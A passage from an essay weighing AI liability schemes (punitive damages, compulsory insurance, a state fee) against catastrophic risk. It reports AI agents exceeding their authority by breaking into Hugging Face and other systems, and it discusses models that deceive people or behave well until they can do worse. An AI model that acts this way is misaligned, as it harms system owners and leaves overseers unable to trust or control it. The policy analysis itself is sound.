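Trout also doubts that punitive damages would give developers a clear signal about what to fix. They might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety work. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer expected to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and could halve this with a $300 million precaution. Suppose it could instead spend $50 million on lawyers who would persuade juries to award a third as much. Hiring them would cut its expected punitive damages by about $667 million. The precaution would then save only about $167 million in punitive damages, plus $55 million in ordinary damages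 for the developer and its insurer. Together these savings are less than the precaution's $300 million cost, so the developer would no longer take it, although the risk to everyone else would be unchanged.

Weil's answer to erratic juries does not cover this, because the lawyers in the example push every award in the same direction. A statutory formula would leave them less to argue about, but they could still dispute the probabilities.

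Trout's remaining objection is that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Weil concedes that if developers and their insurers can be confident that no near miss will lead to a lawsuit, they may take more risk than they should.

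## Which catastrophic risks would lawsuits fail to deter?

A developer pays Weil's punitive damages only after its system has hurt somebody who survives, finds out what happened and sues. The developer in the trillion-dollar example expected to pay $1 billion in punitive damages because its model had a 10% chance of a near miss. If the same model had no chance of a near miss before the catastrophe, the expected punitive damages would be zero. The developer and its insurer would then treat a $1 billion risk as a $110 million one, which is the ordinary judgment-proof problem.

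A developer has to decide on a release before it knows whether a near miss will happen, so its beliefs about the risk matter as much as the facts. Suppose the award would be $10 billion and the true chance of a near miss is 1 in 10. Executives who think the chance is 1 in 1,000 will expect to pay $10 million, not $1 billion. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

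### Dangers that give no warning

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil gave two reasons to expect some failures in between. The first, which he took from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that a system with bad goals may act early and fail, because its developer may change those goals in training if it waits. Weil also thought that even if one dangerous system had no near misses, a slightly different version of it probably would, so a developer would still have a reason to guard against that kind of failure.

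That helps less when a developer releases a series of models. Suppose an early version deceives people clumsily, while a later one behaves well until it has a chance to do something worse. Courts would treat the later version separately, so if it never has a near miss, no award will cover its risk. The first award gives the developer a reason to find out what went wrong, but if it believed it had fixed the problem, it would not expect a second award. Weil told Filan that he did not know whether some kinds of failure have no near misses.

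Lawsuits would probably do more to make AI developers careful about hacking than about engineered diseases. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers could rob one small firm or black out a whole region, and attacks of every size in between leave someone with a loss to sue over. Biological weapons offer fewer such cases. If the police arrest a man who has used a model to plan the release of a new pathogen, they may learn a lot about the model, but there is no plaintiff because he hasn't hurt anyone. If he succeeds, the harm may already be too large for the developer to pay for.

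### Hiding the small failures

Even when a system does have near misses, the cheapest way to prevent them might leave the larger risk in place. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, but he counts it as a way his scheme could fail.

His main protection is elasticity, which gives more weight to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model deceives people and makes mistakes in invoices, can buy a cheap filter that blocks the lies people tend to notice but leaves the model just as dangerous. The elasticity for deception falls from 0.6 to zero and the elasticity for invoices stays at 0.2, so the average is 0.1. A business that lost $2 million through bad invoices would receive $20 million in punitive damages, while someone who lost the same amount through deception would receive none.

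The developer would save no punitive damages by installing the filter, which is what Weil wants. But the whole charge for the larger risk now falls on invoice mistakes, which have little to do with that risk. Elasticity affects how courts divide the charge among injuries but not the size of the charge. If the model caused only one kind of injury, elasticity would make no difference, because that injury's elasticity would equal the average and the two would cancel out.

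A developer gains nothing by hiding its failures if courts award more for rarer near misses, but only while it can pay the larger awards. The table uses the developer with $110 billion, including its insurance, and $1 billion of expected harm from the uninsurable risk. It shows what happens as the developer makes near misses rarer without making the catastrophe any less likely.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Amount plaintiffs could collect | Expected punitive damages |
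|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $110 billion | $110 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $110 billion | $11 million |

Reducing the chance of a near miss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 saves the developer nothing. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 saves $890 million, while halving the chance of a catastrophe would save only $500 million. A developer that can hide nearly all its failures therefore has more reason to hide them than to make the model safer.

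A company that fixes each failure its users report may unintentionally end up with a model whose remaining failures are the ones users can't see.

### The agent incidents of 2026

About 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing took part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and reached parts of the infrastructure that runs its service, according to a lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Anthropic and Google then disclosed similar incidents. Lotz (2026) writes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving.

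This is encouraging for Weil's scheme, which depends on systems failing in small ways before they fail in large ones. But many of these cases are unconfirmed, and an alarming incident can cause very little harm that a court could compensate. The incidents in the table come from Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November lawsuit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The right-hand column is a rough guess at what the victims could claim.

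| Alleged incident | Likely compensable harm |
|---|---|
| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Cost of investigating and repairing the breach |
| An agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database | Cost of investigating, and perhaps patients' loss of privacy |
| An agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police | Officers' time, if anything |
| An agent obtained Georgia vote counts from behind a paywall | The price of access |
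| An agent tried to enter a University of New Mexico digital library | Little or nothing |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, was the first organisation to sue over the Hugging Face incident. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI, which worked with Hugging Face to resolve the breach, calls the suit "completely without merit". Neither LASST nor the other plaintiffs seeking court orders owned the systems that the agents entered. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, and the four groups that sued in November also want an injunction. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards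 approved by a third party.

Victims might still sue under Weil's scheme. Under current law, Hugging Face could expect to recover little more than its costs unless it proved malice or recklessness, and it may still sue. A chance of winning $100 million might persuade it to. It could also settle privately, which would serve Weil's purpose just as well if the settlement reflected what a jury would have awarded. But a company that works with a developer has reasons to stay on good terms with it.

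Lotz notes that a California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic warns liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

Suppose Hugging Face did sue under Weil's formula. To use invented figures, say the breach cost it $5 million, the test carried $50 million of expected compensable harm, and the expected harm from uninsurable risks was $1 billion. Hugging Face's loss would equal a tenth of the expected compensable harm, so with an average elasticity it would receive $100 million in punitive damages.

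The two sides would probably disagree about every figure except the $5 million. The $1 billion should cover only the risk OpenAI took by running the test, not the risk of selling the model later. The jury would have to consider which other systems the agents might have entered, such as a hospital's or a power company's, and what they might have done there. The $50 million would be hard to estimate while developers were still finding new incidents.

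The elasticity would depend on what OpenAI would have done to prevent the breach. LASST alleges that, for the test, the company switched off safeguards against hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. Closer supervision might be the cheapest precaution, but it would do little to reduce the risk of a customer's agent getting out of control after release. Training agents to stay within their authority even when unwatched would reduce both risks, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. If the jury decided that OpenAI would have chosen closer supervision, and that this made the elasticity a fifth of the average, the award would fall from $100 million to $20 million.

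If the university lost nothing in the attempt on its library, it would receive nothing under the formula, even if the attempt revealed the same danger as the breach at Hugging Face.

Victims also have to know what happened. The November complaint says that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face breach. Florida's filing says that by 25 September OpenAI's agents had carried out several dozen hacks, all without the company's knowledge. Many victims could find out only if a developer searched its own records and told them. Developers might be less willing to do that if each discovery could lead to a large damages award.

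### When the award is larger than the company

Weil's scheme has trouble deterring risks of human extinction even if near misses are common and every victim sues. Weil does not calculate the largest extinction risk that punitive damages could cover. The calculation here uses the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for the harm of extinction, at $10 million a life.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.4 trillion and is certain to have a near miss. Courts can take at most $1.4 trillion from it, about 1/57,000 of the $80 quadrillion loss from extinction, so the largest chance of extinction they can fully charge for is about 1 in 57,000. If a near miss has only a 10% chance of happening, the developer expects to lose at most $140 billion, and the limit falls to about 1 in 570,000.

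| Chance of a near miss | Largest extinction risk covered, $1.4 trillion developer | Largest extinction risk covered, $110 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5.7 million | 1 in 73 million |

Even these limits overstate what plaintiffs could recover. Much of a developer's value comes from expected future profits, and a judgment large enough to bankrupt the developer could destroy most of that value before plaintiffs collected anything.

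Some extinction risks are small enough for the scheme to deter. On AXRP, Weil described a bet with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying the world. The developer expects to gain $50 billion, while everyone else bears an expected cost of $80 billion. Courts could make a developer worth $1.4 trillion expect to pay the full $80 billion if the chance of a near miss were at least about 6%.

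In the same interview, Weil said that if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the award would be too big. He expected other cases in which a reasonable person would have put the chance at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. For extinction, only the 1 in 1 million chance is below the limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance has an expected cost of $80 trillion, 57 times the value of the developer.

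A developer above the limit loses everything in a near miss, whatever the exact risk. If near misses are 10% likely, a developer worth $1.4 trillion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would have to make extinction about 570 times less likely before it would pay less in punitive damages. Halving the risk would save it nothing unless near misses also became rarer. The developer would still have a strong reason not to release a model worth less than the $140 billion it expects to lose. But if the model is worth more, liability gives the developer little reason to make it somewhat safer and a good reason to hide its failures.

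### Races, governments and disbelief

Weil admits several other limits that a larger award would not remove. One is that a developer can make its competitors less careful without directly harming anyone. Suppose Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up with the leaders. OpenAI then rushes out its next system, which hurts people. They could sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks it implausible that a court would make Meta pay for starting the race. He suggests regulating open-source models directly. He also mentions international coordination and exempting developers from antitrust laws that can prevent them from agreeing to slow down together.

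As with election interference, a catastrophe that came about through the gradual failure of political institutions might involve no tort at any stage.

Even with liability, developers would spend too little on safety research, because competitors can use a company's better way of controlling models without paying for it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million in expected damages. The project is worth $150 million to them together, but no developer would pay for it alone. Liability increases the value of safety research to each developer, but Weil still wants prizes, subsidies and government investment to fill the funding gap.

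If one country imposes heavy liability, developers may move to another. They would still be liable for harm they caused in the first country, but its courts might be unable to collect from a company with few assets there. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. He especially wants the United States and China to join, but concedes that this may not be feasible.

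Governments are harder still to deter. The law shields many of them from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to care more about political costs than about damages paid from public funds. Liability would therefore do little to control a government's use of AI, and it would be a much weaker deterrent if a government nationalised the leading developers. A foreign government might also steal a model. The developer could be liable for the resulting harm, but it might have been unable to stop such a powerful attacker however much it spent, so Weil suggests some prescriptive regulation and direct government help with security.

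Finally, lawsuits may not deter a developer whose leaders don't believe in the danger. In 2024, Weil gave the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who he said did not really believe that AI threatened human survival. Weil would rely on compulsory insurance to bring in somebody more cautious, but that helps only with losses below the policy limit.

Other executives may believe in the danger but give little weight to the threat of a lawsuit. Weil says that winner-take-all races may distort developers' decisions in ways that liability does not fully correct. An executive who expects the next model to put the company too far ahead for competitors to catch, and perhaps make it too powerful for courts to control, has little reason to worry about a verdict several years away. Even if an early statute of the kind Weil wants settled what developers would owe, nobody could sue until someone had been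 hurt, and the trial would come later.

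## Would the threat of lawsuits discourage developers from looking for danger?

Developers know much more about frontier models than regulators, judges and university researchers do, and they often learn that a model is dangerous before anyone else. The public therefore has to rely on developers to find out what could go wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason to look less carefully and say less about what they find. In a summary of his article, he calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects.

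Suppose a developer's staff test a new model, find that it sometimes helps users design a pathogen, and write a report. If a terrorist later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can demand the report. It may help them show that the model could have contributed to the attack. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. If the company had never run the test, the lawyers would not have this evidence. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip the test, or stop investigating after the first bad result.

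Chemical manufacturers face the same temptation not to look for danger, and fear of bad publicity would create some of it even without lawsuits. But regulators can order those companies to test their products and report the results, while frontier developers face little regulation of that kind. Ramakrishnan also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in AI, because nobody yet has a good understanding of some of the worst risks, such as a system evading human control. He thinks it would be unwise to assume that developers are much more public-spirited than other manufacturers, though he doesn't believe they are purely selfish.

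### What a study is worth to the developer

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied how liability affects a company's decision to learn about the risks it creates. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report that Shavell found strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

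An invented example shows why. A developer's new model has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 2% and the expected harm to $40 million. A safe model causes no harm. The developer doesn't know which kind it has, but could find out by doing a study.

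Without the study, the developer should not buy the safeguard, because nine times out of ten the money would be wasted, and the expected harm is $10 million. With the study, it can buy the safeguard only if the model is dangerous, so the safeguard and the remaining harm together cost an average of $6 million. The study is therefore worth $4 million to society.

| | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Value of the study |
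|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Developer under strict liability | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Developer under negligence, if courts ask what it should have known | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Developer under negligence, if courts ask only what it did know | $0 | $2 million | Less than nothing |

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm, so it values the study as much as society does. Under negligence, a developer that finds the danger and buys the safeguard owes nothing for the $40 million of expected harm that remains. If courts would hold the developer liable for missing the danger, it would therefore pay up to $8 million for a study worth only $4 million to society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this argument, that negligence can make companies investigate too much, to another 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and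 Shavell.

The incentive reverses if courts consider only what the developer actually knew. A developer that skips the study owes nothing, because it acted reasonably, given what it knew, in not buying the safeguard. Doing the study could only oblige it to spend $20 million on the safeguard.

American law is closer to holding developers responsible for what they should have known. The Pennsylvania decision on harmful drugs, for example, covers a company that should have known its drug was too dangerous to sell. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge companies by reasonable practice, even if common practice is worse. It argues that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore carry legal weight. A developer that skipped a test recommended in such a standard would find it hard to plead ignorance. But there may be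 no recommended test for a new kind of danger.

The plaintiff also has to show that the missing test would have prevented her injury, but judges sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi said that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, developers would profit less from remaining ignorant.

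These results also depend on the developer being able to pay for the harm it causes. If the developer in the example could pay only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard would reduce its expected damages for a dangerous model from $10 million to $4 million. It would not spend $20 million to save $6 million, so it would have no financial reason to find out whether the model was dangerous. A negligence rule would not help, because even a developer certain to lose in court would rather face $10 million in expected damages than spend $20 million on the safeguard. Large developers can pay for most accidents, so their incentive to investigate is weakest for catastrophes.

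Insurance can further weaken the incentive to look for danger. A company that insures before testing pays a premium based on the average risk. If it tests first and finds that its model is dangerous, it may have to pay far more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes financial risk may therefore prefer not to know, although their earlier work found that this problem disappears if insurers can't tell which companies have investigated. Weil wants AI insurers to look at test results when they set premiums, so they would know which companies had tested. An insurer could avoid the problem by charging more for untested models or refusing to cover them.

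### When the study becomes evidence

Strict liability looks best in the example partly because the plaintiffs can always prove that the model caused their injuries. Suppose instead that they would have an even chance of proving it without the study but would be certain to prove it with the study's records. A strictly liable developer would then expect to pay $5 million without the study and $6 million with it, so it would refuse the study even if it were free. Under the version of negligence based on what the developer should have known, it would expect to pay $5 million without the study and $2 million with it, so it would still pay up to $3 million for the study.

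This supports Ramakrishnan's view that strict liability is at most a partial solution. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the developer knew of the danger, but the developer also can't use a good investigation as a defence. Evidence of fault can still increase damages under strict liability, because juries tend to award more for pain and suffering, and may add punitive damages, when they think a company behaved badly. A legislature could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks the loss of deterrence would outweigh the benefit, since compensatory damages alone can deter far too little.

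He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would make misuse more likely but harder to trace. He says that under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of misuse being harder to trace, whereas under negligence the developer must worry that a jury will find the riskier release careless.

This overstates the difference, because a strictly liable developer also has to pay for more harm if misuse increases. Strict liability fails here only if publishing the weights reduces the share of harm that victims can trace to the model by a larger factor than it increases the harm. Suppose publishing would raise expected harm from $50 million to $100 million. If the traceable share fell from 100% to 30%, the developer's expected damages would fall from $50 million to $30 million, so it would publish. If the share fell only to 60%, its expected damages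 would rise to $60 million, and it would keep the weights private.

Weil's punitive damages would make more money depend on test results, because he wants experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe from tests of the model. In his drug trial example, an internal report that persuaded the jury to put the risk at 0.2% instead of 0.02% would cost the developer $1.8 billion. A reassuring report could save it just as much, so the developer would have good reason to run the tests it expected to pass and avoid the others.

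A developer that discovers it has caused more harm than it can pay for may also become more reckless before it loses in court. Ramakrishnan describes how such a company might rush out a risky new product in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the product caused a second disaster, the company would lose little more than it was going to lose anyway. He thinks a negligence rule may restrain it somewhat, since a jury deciding whether it was careful the first time might hold its later conduct against it.

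### What companies do when they expect lawsuits

The chatbot cases give developers reasons both to test and to hide bad results. In *Raine*, OpenAI argued in its defense that GPT-4o had passed its mental-health tests, as shown by the company's published safety scorecard. Plaintiffs in several cases accuse OpenAI of testing too little. In *First County Bank*, the plaintiff also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board despite knowing that testing had been cut short. These complaints show developers that skipping tests can also be used against them.

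But a scorecard helps a developer only if its AI model passes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a company that can choose whether to reveal what it learns. The company publishes good news and withholds bad news, because customers can't tell whether a silent company found a problem or never looked. OpenAI's use of its scorecard fits that pattern, although one favourable result does not show that OpenAI hid an unfavourable one.

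Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach while the industry was facing lawsuits, and Anthropic's share-offering documents warned investors about liability for autonomous systems. These disclosures count against the strongest form of Ramakrishnan's claim, that legal risk will silence developers. They are weaker evidence about how hard developers look for problems, since outsiders can't count the tests a company decided not to run. Securities law also gives a company selling shares a reason to disclose its risks, and the disclosures came before any court had imposed damages on the scale Weil wants.

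Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that lawyers for injured drivers have helped start car recalls by investigating defects. He worries that plaintiffs would investigate less if they no longer had to prove fault, but expects the prospect of larger awards to keep many of them investigating.

Hospitals offer a more direct test of what happens when an organisation admits its mistakes. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not explain the whole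 drop, but openness did not lead to a surge in lawsuits.

An AI developer could not count on the same result. A hospital that admits an error usually owes ordinary compensation to one patient, who often already suspects that something went wrong. Under Weil's scheme, a developer that admitted a near miss might owe 200 times ordinary compensation to people who might otherwise never have known whom to sue.

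Aviation encourages people to report near misses by protecting those who do. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' and air traffic controllers' accounts of their mistakes and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days. The system has received more than a million reports, which is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing an airline, so the system is weak evidence about how companies respond to tort liability.

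### Remedies, and what they cost plaintiffs

The most direct remedy is to make developers test their models and report the results. A duty to report is not enough, because Polinsky and Shavell find that companies investigate less when they must reveal bad news. A duty to test would solve this if regulators knew what to require, but they rarely do. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Mandatory testing would give plaintiffs more evidence, but it could also make negligence harder to prove, because a developer whose model had passed every required test would cite the results as evidence of care.

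Legal protection for safety research would let developers investigate dangers without having their analysis used against them in court. Federal courts already refuse to let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although the plaintiff can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could exclude a developer's internal safety analysis from evidence but still let plaintiffs use the developer's logs.

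This remedy would hurt plaintiffs the most. In the power-grid example, the widow might lose her best evidence of negligence or recklessness, the report showing that the developer knew its model could carry out such an attack. Under strict liability she would not need to prove knowledge, but she might still need the report to prove causation. Juries under Weil's proposal would also lose much of the information they need to estimate the risk of catastrophe. A legislature could limit the harm by protecting only reports that the developer promptly gave to a regulator.

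Whistleblower rights place almost no burden on plaintiffs and may give them a witness. If a safety researcher could report a danger without being fired, executives would find it harder to hide a bad result. But she can only report what somebody has found, and a company worried about leaks might let fewer employees see the results.

If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can also tell the jury to assume that the records were damaging. This rule does not cover a test that nobody ran, but a legislature could go further and let juries accept the plaintiffs' estimate of a risk that the developer had failed to investigate. In the drug trial, where the plaintiffs' expert put the risk at 2%, the award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. A developer that believed its model was safer would then want to run tests to prove it. The plaintiffs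 would still have to show that a responsible developer would have run the test, which brings back some of the argument about fault that strict liability avoids.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that had no competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators.

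The extra damages would have to be large to make concealment unprofitable. If victims had only a 1 in 20 chance of discovering a hidden failure, the developer would have to pay, in total, 20 times what it would owe if it had disclosed the failure. The punitive damages would then be 19 times the compensation, well above the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court usually allows. The law could make the developer pay a penalty to the government instead, but the plaintiff would receive none of it.

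Ramakrishnan's extra damages also apply only after a successful lawsuit. A developer that hid a failure so well that no victim ever identified it would pay nothing. He doubts that any change to liability can fully solve this problem. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

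## Can compulsory insurance or a state fund cover the rest?

Weil's punitive damages apply only after a near miss, but developers pay insurance premiums whether or not anything goes wrong. Compulsory insurance could therefore make them pay for dangers that produce no near miss before a catastrophe. Weil's scheme includes such insurance and would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

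### An insurer's permission

A strict version of the rule would apply before training as well as before release. The developer would first forecast what the model will be able to do, based on its earlier models and the computing power it plans to use. The law would set the required cover based on those abilities, perhaps $500 million for a model that can find serious flaws in software and $10 billion for one that can attack a power grid without human help. The developer could not start training until an insurer agreed to provide that cover. After training, tests would replace the forecast. If the model proved more capable than expected, the developer would have to buy more cover before releasing it, and the insurer could refuse or insist on better safeguards.

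The insurer's agreement matters because its staff may be more worried than the developer's. Suppose the developer's executives think there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a claim that exhausts a $10 billion policy. By their estimate, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so they wouldn't spend $3 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 has to charge at least $10 million a year. If it offers to halve the premium in return for the safeguard, the executives have a reason to buy it, because they would save $5 million a year in premiums.

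Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects such disagreements because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Economists call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

Insurers can also refuse to sell cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers already regulate American AI by withdrawing cover, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, it would halt development. Trout calls that a pyrrhic victory for the people who would welcome it.

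Compulsory insurance does little about harm above the policy limit, because the insurer pays nothing beyond that limit. In the trillion-dollar example, the $300 million precaution that halves the chance of a catastrophe would save an insurer with a $10 billion policy only $5 million in expected claims.

Liability insurance also depends on the developer being liable. The Institute for Law & AI published comments, written in a personal capacity, on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). The comments criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its liability insurer owes them nothing either and has no reason to charge for the danger.

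### The nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required owners of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance against catastrophe, while limiting their liability. Congress passed it because utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell.

A reactor's owner bears all the liability to the public for an accident there. After a severe release of radiation, it must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to show that it was careless. The table shows where the money would come from after an accident at one reactor. Its figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

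| Source | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the pool | The same owners, up to $7.9 million for each reactor | $750 million |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Only American Nuclear Insurers, a group of ordinary insurance companies that share the risk, sells the site policy. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its policy in 2025, or 0.3% of the $500 million cover. According to the group, the $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, so payments for one accident reduce what is left for the next.

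The industry pool holds no money until an accident happens. Each owner would then pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years at that rate, so some victims might have to wait.

Once the total reaches $16.3 billion, the owners owe nothing more. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act does not specify a source of funding.

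No American nuclear accident has come close to that limit. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, including living expenses for families who had left the area. The site policy has a good record, but nobody has ever had to collect from the industry pool.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims or taxpayers would have to bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

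Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters answer that victims are more certain to get money than they would be through an ordinary lawsuit. The industry still says it will not build new reactors without the limit.

### A nuclear system for AI

Trout wants a similar system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved a biological weapon or critical infrastructure. Developers' liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited.

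Liability would be strict, so a developer would be liable even if it had been careful. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and not the business that used the model. Without exclusivity, several companies would need insurance against the same disaster, and insurers have limited capital to back their policies. Trout also thinks developers are usually in the best position to prevent such a disaster.

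He wants a limit because premiums for unlimited liability would be prohibitive. He answers the objection that a limit would encourage developers to take risks by arguing that their liability is already limited to what they can pay. A law that set the limit well above that amount and required developers to buy insurance would leave them with more at stake than they have now. He doubts that a limit much higher than $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

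That reply works for the developer in the trillion-dollar example, but not for one worth $1.4 trillion. The first developer and its insurer could pay only $110 billion, so a $200 billion limit would not reduce its expected damages. Without a limit, the richer developer would face expected damages of $1 billion from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The $300 million precaution would cut those damages by $500 million, so the developer would take it. With a $200 billion limit, its expected damages would be $200 million. The precaution would cut them by only $100 million, so the developer would refuse it.

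Trout also argues that a higher limit would mostly make developers do less, not take more care. That is the right result for a dangerous model that is worth little to anyone. He adds that premiums should stay affordable because frontier AI benefits people who don't pay for it, which is a version of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. That is a reason for some subsidy, but a limit on liability gives the largest subsidy to the developers whose models could do the most harm.

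### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge developers for the harm that private insurance can't cover. Anyone training a model above a certain amount of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. If the government thought a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion, and halving that chance would save the developer $500 million.

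The fee would work even if near misses were impossible. It would also deal better than punitive damages with risks too large for the developer to pay for. If human extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, the fee for a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would be $80 trillion. No developer could pay that, so none could legally train the model. Under punitive damages, a developer could train it anyway and hope to avoid a near miss. No government could pay compensation after an extinction, and Trout accepts that for such risks his fee is really a tax.

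A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. Trout proposes paying them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and an answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the experts predict on average that 10% of them will put a risk above 1 in 1,000, but 25% do. Those 25% earn a bonus. This gives an expert with an unusual opinion a reason to report it, because her own opinion is some evidence that others share it and that the group has underestimated how many. The method rewards honesty only if she expects most of the others to be honest.

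Developers have a reason to understate their own risks, because a low estimate means a low fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. A developer could then gain only by exaggerating its rivals' risks. He also suggests fining developers that agree on their answers in advance.

Even if paying experts made them answer the survey honestly, their answers would not show which of them is right about the size of the risk. The survey would still have advantages over a jury, because it would draw on many experts instead of two and the developer would know the price before it began training.

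It is less clear how a careful developer would earn a lower fee. The federal government used to charge nuclear plants for its backing at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, and Trout objects that this rewarded operators only for building smaller plants. He recommends basing his own fee on effective compute. That would have the same defect unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, which outside experts may know little about.

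### Quadratic financing

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors can use the results. (The government would then have to find the money for victims elsewhere.) To choose the projects, he would use quadratic financing, a method of matching private contributions that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. Developers give money to the projects they want, and the government adds more to projects that have many supporters. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

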